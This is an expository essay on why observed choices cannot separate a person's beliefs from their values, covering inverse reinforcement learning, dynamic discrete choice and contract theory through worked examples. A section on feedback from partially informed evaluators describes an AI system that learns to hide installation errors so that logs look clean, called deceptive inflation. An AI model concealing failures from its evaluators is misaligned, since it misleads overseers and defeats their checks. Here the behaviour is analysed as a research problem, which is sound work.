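Economists have used almost the same model, called *dynamic discrete choice*, since the 1980s, for example to study when a bus company replaces its engines. They attribute the variation in people's choices to temporary influences the analyst can't see. Many machine learning researchers instead assume that the decision maker gets a bonus for varying her actions. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two assumptions lead to identical behaviour with suitable units, so both fields face the same ambiguity.

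### The driver and the bridge

Suppose a driver can get to work by a road that always takes 20 minutes or by a bridge route that takes 10 minutes if the bridge is open and 30 if it is closed. She takes the road on 73 percent of mornings, so her log odds of taking it are about 1. Assume that 10 minutes of driving cost her one unit. Let *v* be how much she likes the view from the road, and *b* the probability she gives to the bridge being open. The road is worth *v* − 2 to her, and the bridge route is worth −*b* − 3(1 − *b*), or 2*b* − 3. Her log odds are the difference between them:

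$$(v - 2) - (2b - 3) = 1 + v - 2b$$

This equals 1 whenever *v* = 2*b*. She may be sure that the bridge is open and value the view at 2 units, or be sure that it is closed and not care about the view. Every combination in between that satisfies *v* = 2*b* fits equally well.

| Believed chance that the bridge is open | Value of the view | How often she takes the road now | How often she would if she learned that the bridge was open |
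|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 units | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 1 unit | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 73% | 27% |

If the bridge is always open, an algorithm that assumes she knows this will choose the first row. A navigation app that relied on this result would keep sending her along the road for a view she may not care about, adding 10 minutes a day to her travel time.

We also assumed that she prefers shorter drives. If she instead enjoys driving, by one unit for every 10 minutes, and knows that the bridge is open, the road is worth 2 to her and the bridge route 1. She will again take the road on 73 percent of mornings. We therefore cannot tell from her choices whether she wants a short drive and is wrong about the bridge, or knows it is open and prefers the longer route.

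This mistake doesn't always matter. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an algorithm meant only to imitate someone doesn't need to find her true preferences, as long as the ones it infers help it copy her.

### A reward that fits any world model

The bridge is not a special case. Take any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen, and set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it:

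$$r(s,a) = \ln P(a\mid s)$$

Suppose that the value *V* of every state is zero. The future then adds nothing to *Q*, so *Q*(*s*, *a*) is just ln *P*(*a* | *s*). The second equation now gives

$$V(s) = \ln\sum_a e^{\ln P(a\mid s)} = \ln\sum_a P(a\mid s) = \ln 1 = 0$$

so the supposition was consistent. With a discount factor below 1 the equations have only one solution, so this must be it, and the third equation returns exactly the behaviour we started with. The transition probabilities appear only in a sum that multiplies them by zero. The reward therefore fits the behaviour whatever the person believes about the effects of her actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this fact in a proof that links inverse reinforcement learning to simply fitting the choice frequencies.

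For the driver, this reward is −0.31 for taking the road, −1.31 for taking the bridge route and zero for everything afterwards. It describes someone who cares which way she turns at the junction but not how long the journey takes. An analyst could reasonably reject that as a description of a commuter, but even the rewards in the table, which involved only driving time and the view, did not determine what she believed.

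We can find all the other explanations by taking logarithms in the third equation and rearranging:

$$r(s,a) = \ln P(a\mid s) + V(s) - \beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Choose any world model *p* and any values *V*, and this formula gives a reward that fits.

Counting the unknowns, as Rawat and Rust also do, shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose there are 10 states with 4 actions in each. The choice frequencies in a state add up to 1, so complete knowledge of the person's behaviour gives us 3 independent numbers per state, or 30 in all. Each of the 40 combinations of state and action has one unknown reward and 10 transition probabilities, of which 9 are free because they also add up to 1. Even if we already know the discount factor, we have only 30 numbers to find 400 unknowns, made up of 40 rewards and 360 transition probabilities. Of the 370 that remain free, 10 are the values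 *V* and 360 are the world model.

### Reward shaping

An analyst who knows the world model still can't determine the 10 values from behaviour. Changing them while keeping *p* fixed, which is called *reward shaping*, moves reward from one step to another without affecting what the agent does.

Suppose we know that the driver gives the bridge an even chance of being open and likes the view by 1 unit. We have assumed that she dislikes finding the bridge closed by 3 units. She would behave the same way if she disliked that by only 2 units but also disliked setting out on the bridge route by 0.5, perhaps because of the traffic lights. The bridge route is worth −2 on average in both cases (ignoring discounting, since the trip is short). Kang shows that, once we know the world model and the discount factor, every remaining ambiguity in the reward has this form.

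A shaped reward predicts the same choices as the original until the world changes. If engineers repair the bridge so that it never closes, and the driver knows this, the original reward predicts that she will take the road half the time, while the shaped reward predicts 62 percent. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The robot failed completely when trained with a reward that partly reflected how its undamaged body moved. It learned to crawl when trained by a method designed to remove that part of the reward.

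Economists usually rule out shaping by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state, such as the cost of a new bus engine. Kang regards this as a normalisation, because it doesn't restrict the behaviour the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong figure can lead to wrong predictions when circumstances change. I think Rawat and Rust's warning matters more for anyone who wants to use the reward in a new setting. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing people in two different environments can also help, if we know how both work.

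None of this removes the other 360 unknowns. Even if we fix the reward for one action in each state, every possible world model still has exactly one reward function that fits the observed choices.

### How a false belief becomes a reward

Analysts usually settle the world model by assuming rational expectations, so they use the true transition probabilities, *T*, in place of the person's beliefs. If her beliefs are really *p*, the formula above shows what goes wrong. Apart from shaping, the inferred reward is

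$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\sum_{s'}\big[p(s'\mid s,a)-T(s'\mid s,a)\big]V(s')$$

The second term is the amount by which she overestimates the value of what follows the action. The algorithm treats this error as part of what she wants. If she is sure the bridge is closed but it is actually open, she expects to lose 3 units by taking the bridge route when she would lose only 1. The algorithm then infers that she dislikes the bridge route itself by 2 units, which leads to the same choices as liking the view from the road by 2 units.

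The formula multiplies the error in belief by what is at stake, so a small mistake can look like a strong preference. Suppose a worker overestimates by one percentage point the chance that he will lose his job if he asks for a raise, and keeping the job is worth 100 units to him. If he would have asked half the time knowing the true risk, he will ask only 27 percent of the time with his mistaken belief. The algorithm will infer that he dislikes asking by about 1 unit, as if he were shy.

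Some newer methods, called *model-free*, never estimate the transition probabilities and instead learn directly from records of which state followed each action. This avoids a difficult calculation, but the records come from the real world rather than from the person's beliefs about it. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods therefore still implicitly assume rational expectations.

Assuming correct beliefs may be unsafe even when the algorithm learns from experts. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis, by Rust and three co-authors, that attributes poor choices of serve to players' distorted beliefs about their chances of winning. The researchers could treat the goal as known, because a server presumably wants to win the game. But most people use inverse reinforcement learning because they don't know the goal.

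Researchers have mostly studied how much behaviour leaves undetermined about an agent's reward. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how much it leaves undetermined about the agent's world model, and what an AI system might do given that uncertainty.

### Is this the same as Karni's rescaling?

Karni's rescaling changes a person's probabilities and multiplies her utilities in each state by a positive number to compensate. The formula for the reward does something similar, but it allows much larger changes. Rescaling can make money matter more or less to her when it rains, but it can't make her prefer less money to more. It also can't give a probability of zero to an event that affects her choices.

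In inverse reinforcement learning, we can offset a change in the assumed belief by adding to the reward or subtracting from it. The same choice could therefore come from a driver who was certain the bridge was open or one who was certain it was closed, and the driver could even have wanted a long journey instead of a short one.

The extra freedom exists because we have less data than Savage's theory assumes. In his theory, we know how a person ranks every possible assignment of outcomes to states, so we can see how the ranking changes when we change the outcome in just one state. Here we only see the driver choose between two routes as they are. If we offered her 5 dollars to be paid only if she took the bridge route and found the bridge closed, her response would show whether she thought the bridge might be closed.

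Drèze's student could influence her exam result, as the driver influences her journey. Watching how much the student studied would not have revealed her beliefs, so the analyst had to offer her many different bets on the result.

### When the whole way of choosing is unknown

So far we have assumed that people choose by the logit rule, given what they believe. But people also forget things, give in to temptation and fail to plan ahead. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat everything that turns a person's reward into behaviour, including her false beliefs, as one unknown called the *planner*. They ask what we can infer from all of her behaviour if we know neither her reward nor her planner.

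The answer is that any reward at all is possible. For any reward, we can imagine a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour regardless. Suppose for simplicity that the driver always takes the road. These accounts all fit:

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | She takes the road whatever she values |
| Taking the road | She does what is most rewarding at that moment |
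| Not taking the road | She does what is least rewarding at that moment |

We can also reverse any sensible account of her. If she seems to want a short journey and to be fairly good at getting one, perhaps she wants a long journey and is equally bad at getting one. Watching her on other roads doesn't help, because we can extend each account to cover whatever she does there.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these explanations look contrived, but preferring simpler ones, as scientists normally do, doesn't rule them out. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a reward and planner fit the behaviour, running the planner on the reward generates that behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each account in the table consists of that description plus a few lines of code,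 so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.

A sensible account would probably be longer, because it must also specify which of her actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The behaviour consists only of the prices they offered, so a sensible account has to add how much of each price came from the digits and how much from liking the goods. Under the usual mathematical version of Occam's razor, each additional bit of length halves an explanation's initial probability, so an account only 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely.

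Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible account is longer. This could be false if the shortest way to describe human behaviour is in terms of goals and biases. But the case against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing an account adds only two minus signs to the program, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether the driver wants a short journey or a long one. The argument does assume a reasonable programming language, since anyone could invent one in which their favourite explanation is very short.

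People work out one another's goals every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this we must share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that neither behaviour nor a preference for simplicity supplies these assumptions. If the driver reached a closed bridge and swore, most of us would conclude that she had wanted to get across, because we assume that people swear when they are disappointed and not when they are pleased.

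## What extra data let a learning algorithm separate goals from mistaken beliefs?

An algorithm that sees only which route a driver takes cannot tell whether she likes the view along it or wrongly thinks the bridge on another route is closed. It could do better if it already knew what she wanted, saw her drive under other conditions, or had reliable information about how people think. Researchers have tried all three, and each works only if something else about the driver stays fixed.

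### When the goal is known

The tennis study mentioned in the previous section, *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), infers what top players believe about their own serves by assuming that they want to win. It examines whether players aimed their serves to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body.

Suppose a player serves left and right equally often, but wins 68 percent of the points when he serves left and 60 percent when he serves right. If we know he cares only about winning, we can infer that he is wrong about at least one direction, because he would mix the two only if he thought they were equally good. If we didn't know his goal, we might conclude instead that he likes serving to the right.

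The server's choices don't show whether he thinks both directions win 60 percent of the time or both win 68 percent, so knowing the reward doesn't determine all of his beliefs. Anderson and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that the servers' beliefs follow a formula with 32 adjustable numbers. They fitted the formula to both the players' choices and the results of the points, which probably pulls the estimated beliefs towards the truth.

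Anderson and colleagues found that the chance of winning differed between serve directions for most of the ten pairings of top players they examined closely. Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a *service game* against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 percent by always choosing the best direction. (A service game is a series of points with the same server, won by the first player to have at least four points and a lead of two.) The gain would shrink once Djokovic noticed and adapted. They mainly blame mistaken beliefs rather than an inability to plan, because a player with correct beliefs who tried only to win the current point would do almost as well as one who planned the whole game.

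But "wanting to win" can mean several things, and the inferred beliefs depend on which one the analyst chooses:

| Server and receiver | Service games actually won | Share implied by the server's inferred beliefs if he tries to win each point | The same, if he tries to win the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agassi to Sampras | 87% | 85% | 72% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 72% | 58% |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 71% | 65% |
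| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 85% | 80% |

Andy Murray was far too pessimistic about his serve if he was trying to win the game, but about right overall if he was trying to win each point, in which case he misjudged only which serves were best. Winning the point was the best-fitting goal in four of the ten pairings, winning with the current serve in three, and winning the game in one. In the other two, a model that assumed no goal did better.

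Other researchers doubt that there are any mistakes to explain. *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates matched the theory of optimal play very closely, and women's somewhat less closely. Anderson and colleagues attribute their different result largely to accounting for where each player had aimed his previous serves. When they left this out, they could reject the hypothesis of equal chances of winning the point for only two of the ten pairings.

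The goal is also open to dispute. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used the same database to study how much risk players take when they serve. A risky serve is harder to return but more likely to miss. Dupuy assumes that players choose perfectly and explains their caution by saying that they enjoy winning long rallies. On this account, 119 of 151 players value a point won in a rally more than one won with the serve alone, although the estimate is statistically significant for only 76 of them. Without this preference, the average player would be 2.4 percentage points more likely to win a match and could expect about $33,000 more in prize money at the US Open.

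An analyst who assumed that players wanted only to win would interpret the same cautious serves as a mistake about the odds. Dupuy points out that top players spend about 90 percent of their training time on rallies, even though servers win about 45 percent of their points with unreturned serves. Players may train this way because they enjoy rallies or because they overestimate how much rallies matter.

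### Learning beliefs in one task and using them in another

If we know what someone wants in one situation, we may be able to learn her beliefs there and use them to infer what she wants in another. Reddy, Dragan and Levine developed this idea in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), which assumes that people's poor choices would be good ones if the world worked as they believed. They tested the method in simulations and with 12 participants, and reported that it inferred people's intentions more accurately.

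Suppose the driver sometimes has a train to catch, and on those mornings we are sure she doesn't care about the view. If *b* is the probability she gives to the bridge being open, her log odds of taking the road are 1 − 2*b*. If she takes the road on 38 percent of these mornings, her log odds are about −0.5, so *b* is 0.75. On ordinary mornings she takes the road 73 percent of the time, so her log odds are about 1 and the view must be worth 2*b*, or 1.5 units.

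This assumes that she has the same belief on both kinds of morning, but she might check the traffic news only when she has a train to catch. It also assumes that ten minutes matter as much to her on one kind of morning as on the other, which is unlikely if she could miss a train. If ten minutes matter twice as much on train mornings, her log odds on those mornings are 2 − 4*b*. We should then have inferred that *b* is about 0.63 and the view is worth about 1.25.

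### Several environments or several experts

Even when we know the driver's beliefs, reward shaping can leave us unsure of her goals. In the earlier example, two rewards fitted her choices equally well but would lead to different behaviour once engineers repaired the bridge so that it never closed. We can find out which reward is right by watching her after the repair.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proved a general version of this in 2021. Observe the same person in two environments, and use the formula from the previous section to write her reward in each. Because the reward hasn't changed, the two expressions must be equal for every state and action:

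$$\ln P_1(a\mid s) + V_1(s) - \beta_1\sum_{s'}p_1(s'\mid s,a)V_1(s') = \ln P_2(a\mid s) + V_2(s) - \beta_2\sum_{s'}p_2(s'\mid s,a)V_2(s')$$

With 10 states and 4 actions, this gives 40 equations for 20 unknowns, the values *V*₁ and *V*₂. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a single constant added everywhere.

A change of environment doesn't always help. If the city resurfaced the road but the bridge closed as often as before, both possible rewards would still fit the driver's choices. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the general condition for failure. The method cannot identify the reward if shaping it differently in the two environments can produce the same new reward in both.

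Two people with the same goals can also take the place of two environments, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. They may face different transition probabilities or discount the future differently. Suppose two students find an evening of study equally unpleasant and care equally about passing an exam. One counts a benefit that comes later at 0.9 of its value, the other at 0.5. If their log odds of studying are 0.8 and 0, then

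$$0.9\,G - k = 0.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5\,G - k = 0$$

where *G* is the later benefit they expect from studying and *k* is how unpleasant it is. The only solution is *G* = 2 and *k* = 1. According to Rawat and Rust, Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify the discount factors too.

But *G* is how much the students think studying raises their chance of passing, multiplied by how much they want to pass. If they correctly think studying raises the chance by 0.4, passing is worth 5 units to them. If they think it raises the chance by only 0.2, passing is worth 10. As with the umbrella, we have learned only the product of a belief and a utility.

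All these results treat the transition probabilities as known. The 2021 paper suggests estimating them by counting where each action led, which shows how the world works but not how the person thinks it works. We can see what goes wrong if the driver never hears about the bridge repair. She still thinks the bridge is open half the time, so she still takes the road on 73 percent of mornings. An algorithm that assumes she knows about the repair will look for a single reward that explains her behaviour both before and after it:

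| | Her actual reward | Reward the algorithm infers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of taking the bridge route when the bridge is open | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of taking it when the bridge is closed | 3 | 1 |
| Extra cost of setting out on the bridge route | 0 | 1 |

The inferred reward fits both sets of choices perfectly, so the analyst has no sign that it is wrong. It describes somebody who doesn't mind the detour when the bridge is closed but dislikes the route itself. If the bridge closed for good and she knew it, the algorithm would predict that she takes the road 73 percent of the time, but she would actually take it 88 percent of the time.

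Observing the person in more environments would not solve this problem. In the example with 10 states and 4 actions, each new environment adds 30 numbers about the person's behaviour but up to 360 unknown beliefs. The most recent theory (Kang, 2026) still assumes that beliefs are accurate, because it uses the same transition probabilities for what happens and for what the decision maker expects.

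### Choices near a deadline

Economists can learn about a person's beliefs when the person's decisions end at a known time. Suppose a woman leases a car and decides each month whether to have it serviced. A service is a nuisance, but it makes a breakdown less likely the month after. In the last month of the lease, she won't have to deal with later breakdowns, so her choice shows only how much of a nuisance she finds a service.

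Say she has the car serviced 27 percent of the time in the final month and 50 percent of the time in the month before. Her log odds of having it serviced are −1 and 0, so she must expect the earlier service to raise her utility in the final month by 1 unit. If we know a breakdown would lower her utility by 10 units, she must think the service lowers the risk by 10 percentage points (ignoring discounting). We can compare that belief with what mechanics know.

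In *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, An, Hu and Xiao (2021) proved that choices can, under certain conditions, identify both people's preferences and their beliefs about how their situation will change, without asking them what they believe. They applied their method to American survey data on women's decisions about paid work and found that beliefs about future income could differ greatly from how income actually changed.

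The method depends on payoffs staying the same as the deadline approaches. If the woman with the lease loses interest in a car she is about to give back, we will overestimate how much she thinks a service helps. She might also hope to buy the car, in which case its condition would still matter to her after the lease ends. And if we don't know how bad a breakdown would be for her, we can again estimate only the product of belief and value.

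### Starting from what people are usually like

We can start with assumptions about which goals and beliefs are common, instead of collecting new kinds of choices. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) gave an algorithm prior probabilities for what a person might want, what she might believe and how easily she might give in to temptation. The algorithm then used Bayes' rule to infer all three together from her actions.

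This lets an algorithm treat some actions as mistakes, but the data can't correct a poor prior when two explanations predict the same choices, which is when we most need them to. Love of the view and a false belief about the bridge explain the driver's choices equally well. If we start out thinking the first is nine times as likely as the second, we will still think so after watching the driver for a thousand mornings.

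People face the same difficulty when they judge each other. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational Quantitative Attribution of Beliefs, Desires and Percepts in Human Mentalizing*, showed participants animations of a student looking for lunch. In one, he walks past a Korean food truck to see what is parked round the corner, finds a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people would guess that he was hoping for a Mexican truck that wasn't there that day. Baker and colleagues built a model that uses Bayes' rule to infer beliefs and desires from actions. Its inferences closely matched participants' judgments about the student, somewhat more closely for his desires than for his beliefs.

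This helps explain how people reach such judgements, but doesn't show whether the judgements are right. If the extra walk lowers the student's utility by 1 unit, it is worth taking whenever his estimate of the chance that the Mexican truck is there, multiplied by how much more he would enjoy its food, is greater than 1. He may have thought the truck was quite likely to be there, or thought it unlikely but loved Mexican food. An algorithm that copied human judgement would choose between these explanations as most people do, and would make the same mistakes about unusual people.

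### Learning how people go wrong

An algorithm might be able to learn people's typical errors from data, instead of having them specified in advance. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence turned their goals into actions. The algorithm then used the network to infer the goals behind new actions.

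Shah and colleagues needed extra assumptions, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. They assumed that a person has the same biases in every task. They also assumed either that the algorithm knew the goals in some tasks or that people's choices were close to optimal.

Learning the bias could give better estimates of people's goals than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network only planned approximately, and using it instead of an exact planner lost much more accuracy than learning the bias gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, algorithms would need to combine data with what researchers already know about human biases. Neural networks have improved a great deal since then, so the loss from approximation may now be smaller, but the assumptions are still necessary.

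### Giving an agent many different goals

With an artificial agent, we can often choose the goal ourselves. *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned a model of its environment, and that we can recover it from the agent's choices alone. The better the agent performs and the longer the tasks it can handle, the more accurate its model must be. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that cope well with many changes in their environment.

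To see how this might work, imagine a delivery robot that will cross the bridge route ten times. Before it starts, we let it choose between two targets. It can try to find the bridge open on more than 6 of the trips, or on 6 or fewer. If it chooses "more than 6", but chooses "7 or fewer" when we move the dividing line up to 7, it must give the bridge a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 of being open on each trip. With 100 trips, we could narrow this range to about one percentage point. (This assumes that the robot treats the trips as independent and picks whichever target it thinks more likely.)

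The robot's choices reveal its beliefs because we know that it wants to hit the target and doesn't otherwise care whether the bridge is open. This would be harder with a person. A driver who hoped for an open bridge might choose the optimistic target because a prize would mean more to her in a good week. The proof also doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals, since they don't need to predict what will happen later. It covers only agents that perform well, so their world models are close to the truth. Much of the difficulty in separating goals from beliefs comes from people whose world models are wrong.

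### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Developers often train AI systems by asking people which of two results they prefer and inferring a reward from the answers. This avoids some of the difficulties of learning from actions, because people don't have to carry out the task themselves. But their preferences still depend on what they think happened, and they may have seen only part of it.

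Suppose an AI system installs software and an evaluator reads the log. A successful installation leaves a clean log. A failed one usually leaves an error message, but the system can hide it. The evaluator thinks a clean log means success 90 percent of the time. If success is worth *G* to her and failure is worth nothing, her log odds of preferring a clean log to one with an error are 0.9*G*. She prefers the clean log 86 percent of the time, so her log odds are about 1.8 and *G* is about 2.

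An algorithm that assumes she saw everything will give every clean log a value of 1.8, including those where the installation failed. A system trained on that reward would learn to hide its errors. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) analyses this problem and calls the result *deceptive inflation*. It also describes the opposite problem, in which a system does worse work because it puts too much effort into making a good impression.

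We can correct the reward if we know what the evaluator saw and what she concluded from it. But if we are wrong about her conclusions, and she trusts clean logs only 60 percent of the time, *G* is 3 instead of 2. We also assumed that she considers a hidden failure exactly as bad as a visible one. Without that assumption, we could give hidden failures any value and adjust *G* to fit her answers. Lang and colleagues show that feedback from an evaluator who sees only part of what happened sometimes determines the reward, but sometimes leaves it ambiguous no matter how much feedback we collect.

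In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and Forré show that an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs can be replaced by a more flexible one that covers the true model. They tentatively propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI system, which may already contain much of what people notice and infer. In the installation example, those representations would have to reflect what the evaluator thinks a clean log means. If they instead reflected whether the installation had really worked, the algorithm would again mistake her false belief for something she wanted.

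## Which conclusions hold without separating beliefs from values?

Every method of separating beliefs from values needs extra data or an extra assumption. An analyst needs neither if every combination of beliefs and values that fits the existing data gives the same answer to the question at hand.

The walker who is indifferent about carrying an ordinary umbrella may believe that rain has a probability of 0.1 and value staying dry at 10 units, or she may believe the probability is 0.5 and value staying dry at 2 units. The table shows the heaviest umbrella she would carry after various changes she knows about.

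| Change | If *p* = 0.1 and *L* = 10 | If *p* = 0.5 and *L* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| A coat halves the harm of getting wet | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A new roof shelters her from half of all showers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| She goes out earlier, when rain is 5 percentage points less likely | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| She buys suede shoes, so getting wet is 1 unit worse | 1.1 | 1.5 |

We can predict the effect of multiplying her belief or her dislike of getting wet by a known number, because this multiplies *pL* by the same number. But adding to or subtracting from either one changes *pL* by an amount that depends on the other.

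News can also separate the two accounts. After a forecast that is four times as likely before rain as before a dry day, the walker would carry an umbrella with a burden of up to 3.1 units under the first account and 1.6 under the second. This is consistent with Karni and Schmeidler's point that two analysts with different rescaled probabilities still predict the same choices after a forecast, because their analysts agree about every possible act. Our two accounts agree only about umbrellas that are equally burdensome in all weathers. Even before any forecast, they disagree about an umbrella she pays for only if it rains, since she would pay up to 10 units under the first account and 2 under the second. Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, proves that accounts which agree about all acts also agree after any news, as long as the person updates by Bayes'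 rule and cannot influence what happens.

### Contracts that give the wrong incentives

When people can influence what happens, someone who misjudges their beliefs can lose money. Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, imagine a producer who hires an agent to advertise a concert. After a narrow campaign, demand is equally likely to be low, moderate or high, bringing in 30, 100 or 200 dollars. A wide campaign rules out low demand and leaves the other two equally likely. The narrow campaign takes the agent 1 unit of effort and the wide one takes 3, and the producer can't see which campaign the agent runs.

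The agent's utility is the square root of his pay, but he envies the producer. Money is therefore worth 1.5 times as much to him when demand is moderate as when it is high, and 2.5 times as much when it is low. The producer, unaware of this, infers from his bets that he assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to high, moderate and low demand, although he thinks all three are equally likely.

She offers him 16 dollars, or nothing if demand is low. A wide campaign rules out low demand, which raises the probabilities she ascribes to him to 0.4 for high demand and 0.6 for moderate. By her calculation, the offer is just enough to make the wide campaign worth his while:

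| | Wide campaign | Narrow campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the agent, as the producer sees it | 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 4 − 3 = 1 | 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 1 |
| Actual value to the agent | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 − 3 = 2 | (4 + 6)/3 − 1 = 2.33 |

He accepts the contract and runs the narrow campaign. The producer expected to make 134 dollars on average but makes only 99. She would have made 109 by paying him a flat fee of one dollar for the narrow campaign. An offer of just over 23 dollars would have persuaded him to run the wide campaign and left her with about 127.

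Knowing his true beliefs would not be enough to prevent this. In a second version, envy gives the agent 1 extra unit of utility when demand is moderate and 2 when it is low, but doesn't change what money is worth to him. The producer can now infer his true beliefs from his bets. She offers 36 dollars and expects to make 114, but the agent again prefers the narrow campaign, and she makes 86. She couldn't tell from his bets how much he cared about demand itself, because he would get the extra utility whichever bet he held.

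The producer goes wrong because she learns about the agent only from his bets. If she had watched him choose between campaigns under several contracts, she could have noticed that her account was wrong. The example also assumes that she can't make him pay her. Otherwise she could threaten a large fine for low demand, which is possible only with a narrow campaign.

### When news arrives

Karni's 2007 paper describes a harder case, in which an employer predicts all of someone's present choices correctly and still makes a mistake later. A boat owner hires a skipper for a race between three boats and can't see how hard the skipper trains. The owner thinks hard training raises the chance of winning from 1/4 to 2/3.

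Suppose the owner thinks that the skipper shares these beliefs, that his utility is the square root of his pay in thousands of dollars, and that hard training lowers his utility by 1 unit. In fact, the skipper gets only half as much utility from the same pay if he comes second, and a third as much if he comes last. He is also more pessimistic than the owner thinks, and hard training tires him so much that he gets 31 percent less utility from any pay. These differences cancel out exactly, so the owner correctly predicts how hard the skipper will train under any contract.

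Then one of the other boats withdraws. The owner offers a new contract that pays 64,000 dollars for first place and 25,000 for second.

| | Hard training | Light training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning that the owner ascribes to the skipper | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Chance of winning that the skipper believes in | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Value of the contract to the skipper, as the owner sees it | 6.40 | 6.29 |
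| Actual value to the skipper | 8.25 | 8.67 |

The owner expects the skipper to train hard, but he trains lightly. The news changed the skipper's beliefs but not how tired hard training makes him, so the differences no longer cancel out.

Karni (2008) applies the argument to insurance in *On Optimal Insurance in the Presence of Moral Hazard*. An insurer may know exactly how a customer ranks policies today but be wrong about the beliefs behind that ranking. If new information then makes a new policy necessary, the customer may accept the insurer's offer and take less care than the insurer intended.

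The result depends first on the assumption that effort changes the odds. If training made no difference to the race, the two accounts would still agree after the withdrawal. The second assumption is that effort also changes how much the skipper gets out of his pay, by exactly the amount needed to hide the owner's error. If hard training were only a fixed burden, the owner could have found the error from how the skipper's training responded to different contracts, as with Drèze's student. Karni acknowledges that this makes the example a special case. An exact match would be a remarkable coincidence, but an employer who has seen only a few choices could easily miss the error if the match were approximate.

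### Predicting the effects of a new policy

Economists call a prediction about a change that hasn't happened a *counterfactual*. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to open a shop for one season. She expects to earn *F*, pay *E* to fit out the shop, and sell the fittings afterwards for *S*. Ignoring discounting, her log odds of opening are *F* + *S* − *E*. If women like her open half the time, the sum is zero. With *F* at 4, both of these accounts fit:

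| Change | Share who open if *E* = 4 and *S* = 0 | Share who open if *E* = 10 and *S* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A grant of 1 unit for opening | 73% | 73% |
| A grant of a tenth of the fitting-out cost | 60% | 73% |
| Nobody buys used fittings any more | 50% | Less than 1% |

The first grant adds a known amount to the sum, so we don't need to know what the sum consists of, but we do need to know this for the other two changes. Rewards that differ only by shaping have the same limitation, since they lead to the same prediction about a new toll on the driver's road but different predictions about the repaired bridge.

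*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives general conditions for telling which counterfactual predictions the data determine. The framework covers complicated changes in payoffs and changes in the options people have. The paper applies it to firms entering and leaving a market and to farmers' use of land. In both cases, the data determine some counterfactuals but not others.

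Observed choices determine only a narrow set of counterfactuals, according to *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026), which also works out how far the data limit the rest. For instance, if we know that fitting out the shop costs between 4 and 10 units, the second grant will lead between 60 and 73 percent to open. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2020) shows that when the answer is a single number, the possible values always form an interval like this one. Mild extra assumptions can narrow the interval gradually, so an analyst can see how much each assumption contributes.

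The first prediction in the table holds even if the shop owner's beliefs are false. If she expects to sell her fittings for 6 units when they will sell for only 4, the error is already part of the sum, and a grant of 1 unit doesn't change it. But a published guide to the prices of used fittings would correct the error and lower her log odds by 2. An analyst who assumed she already knew those prices would predict no change.

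### Choosing well whichever account is true

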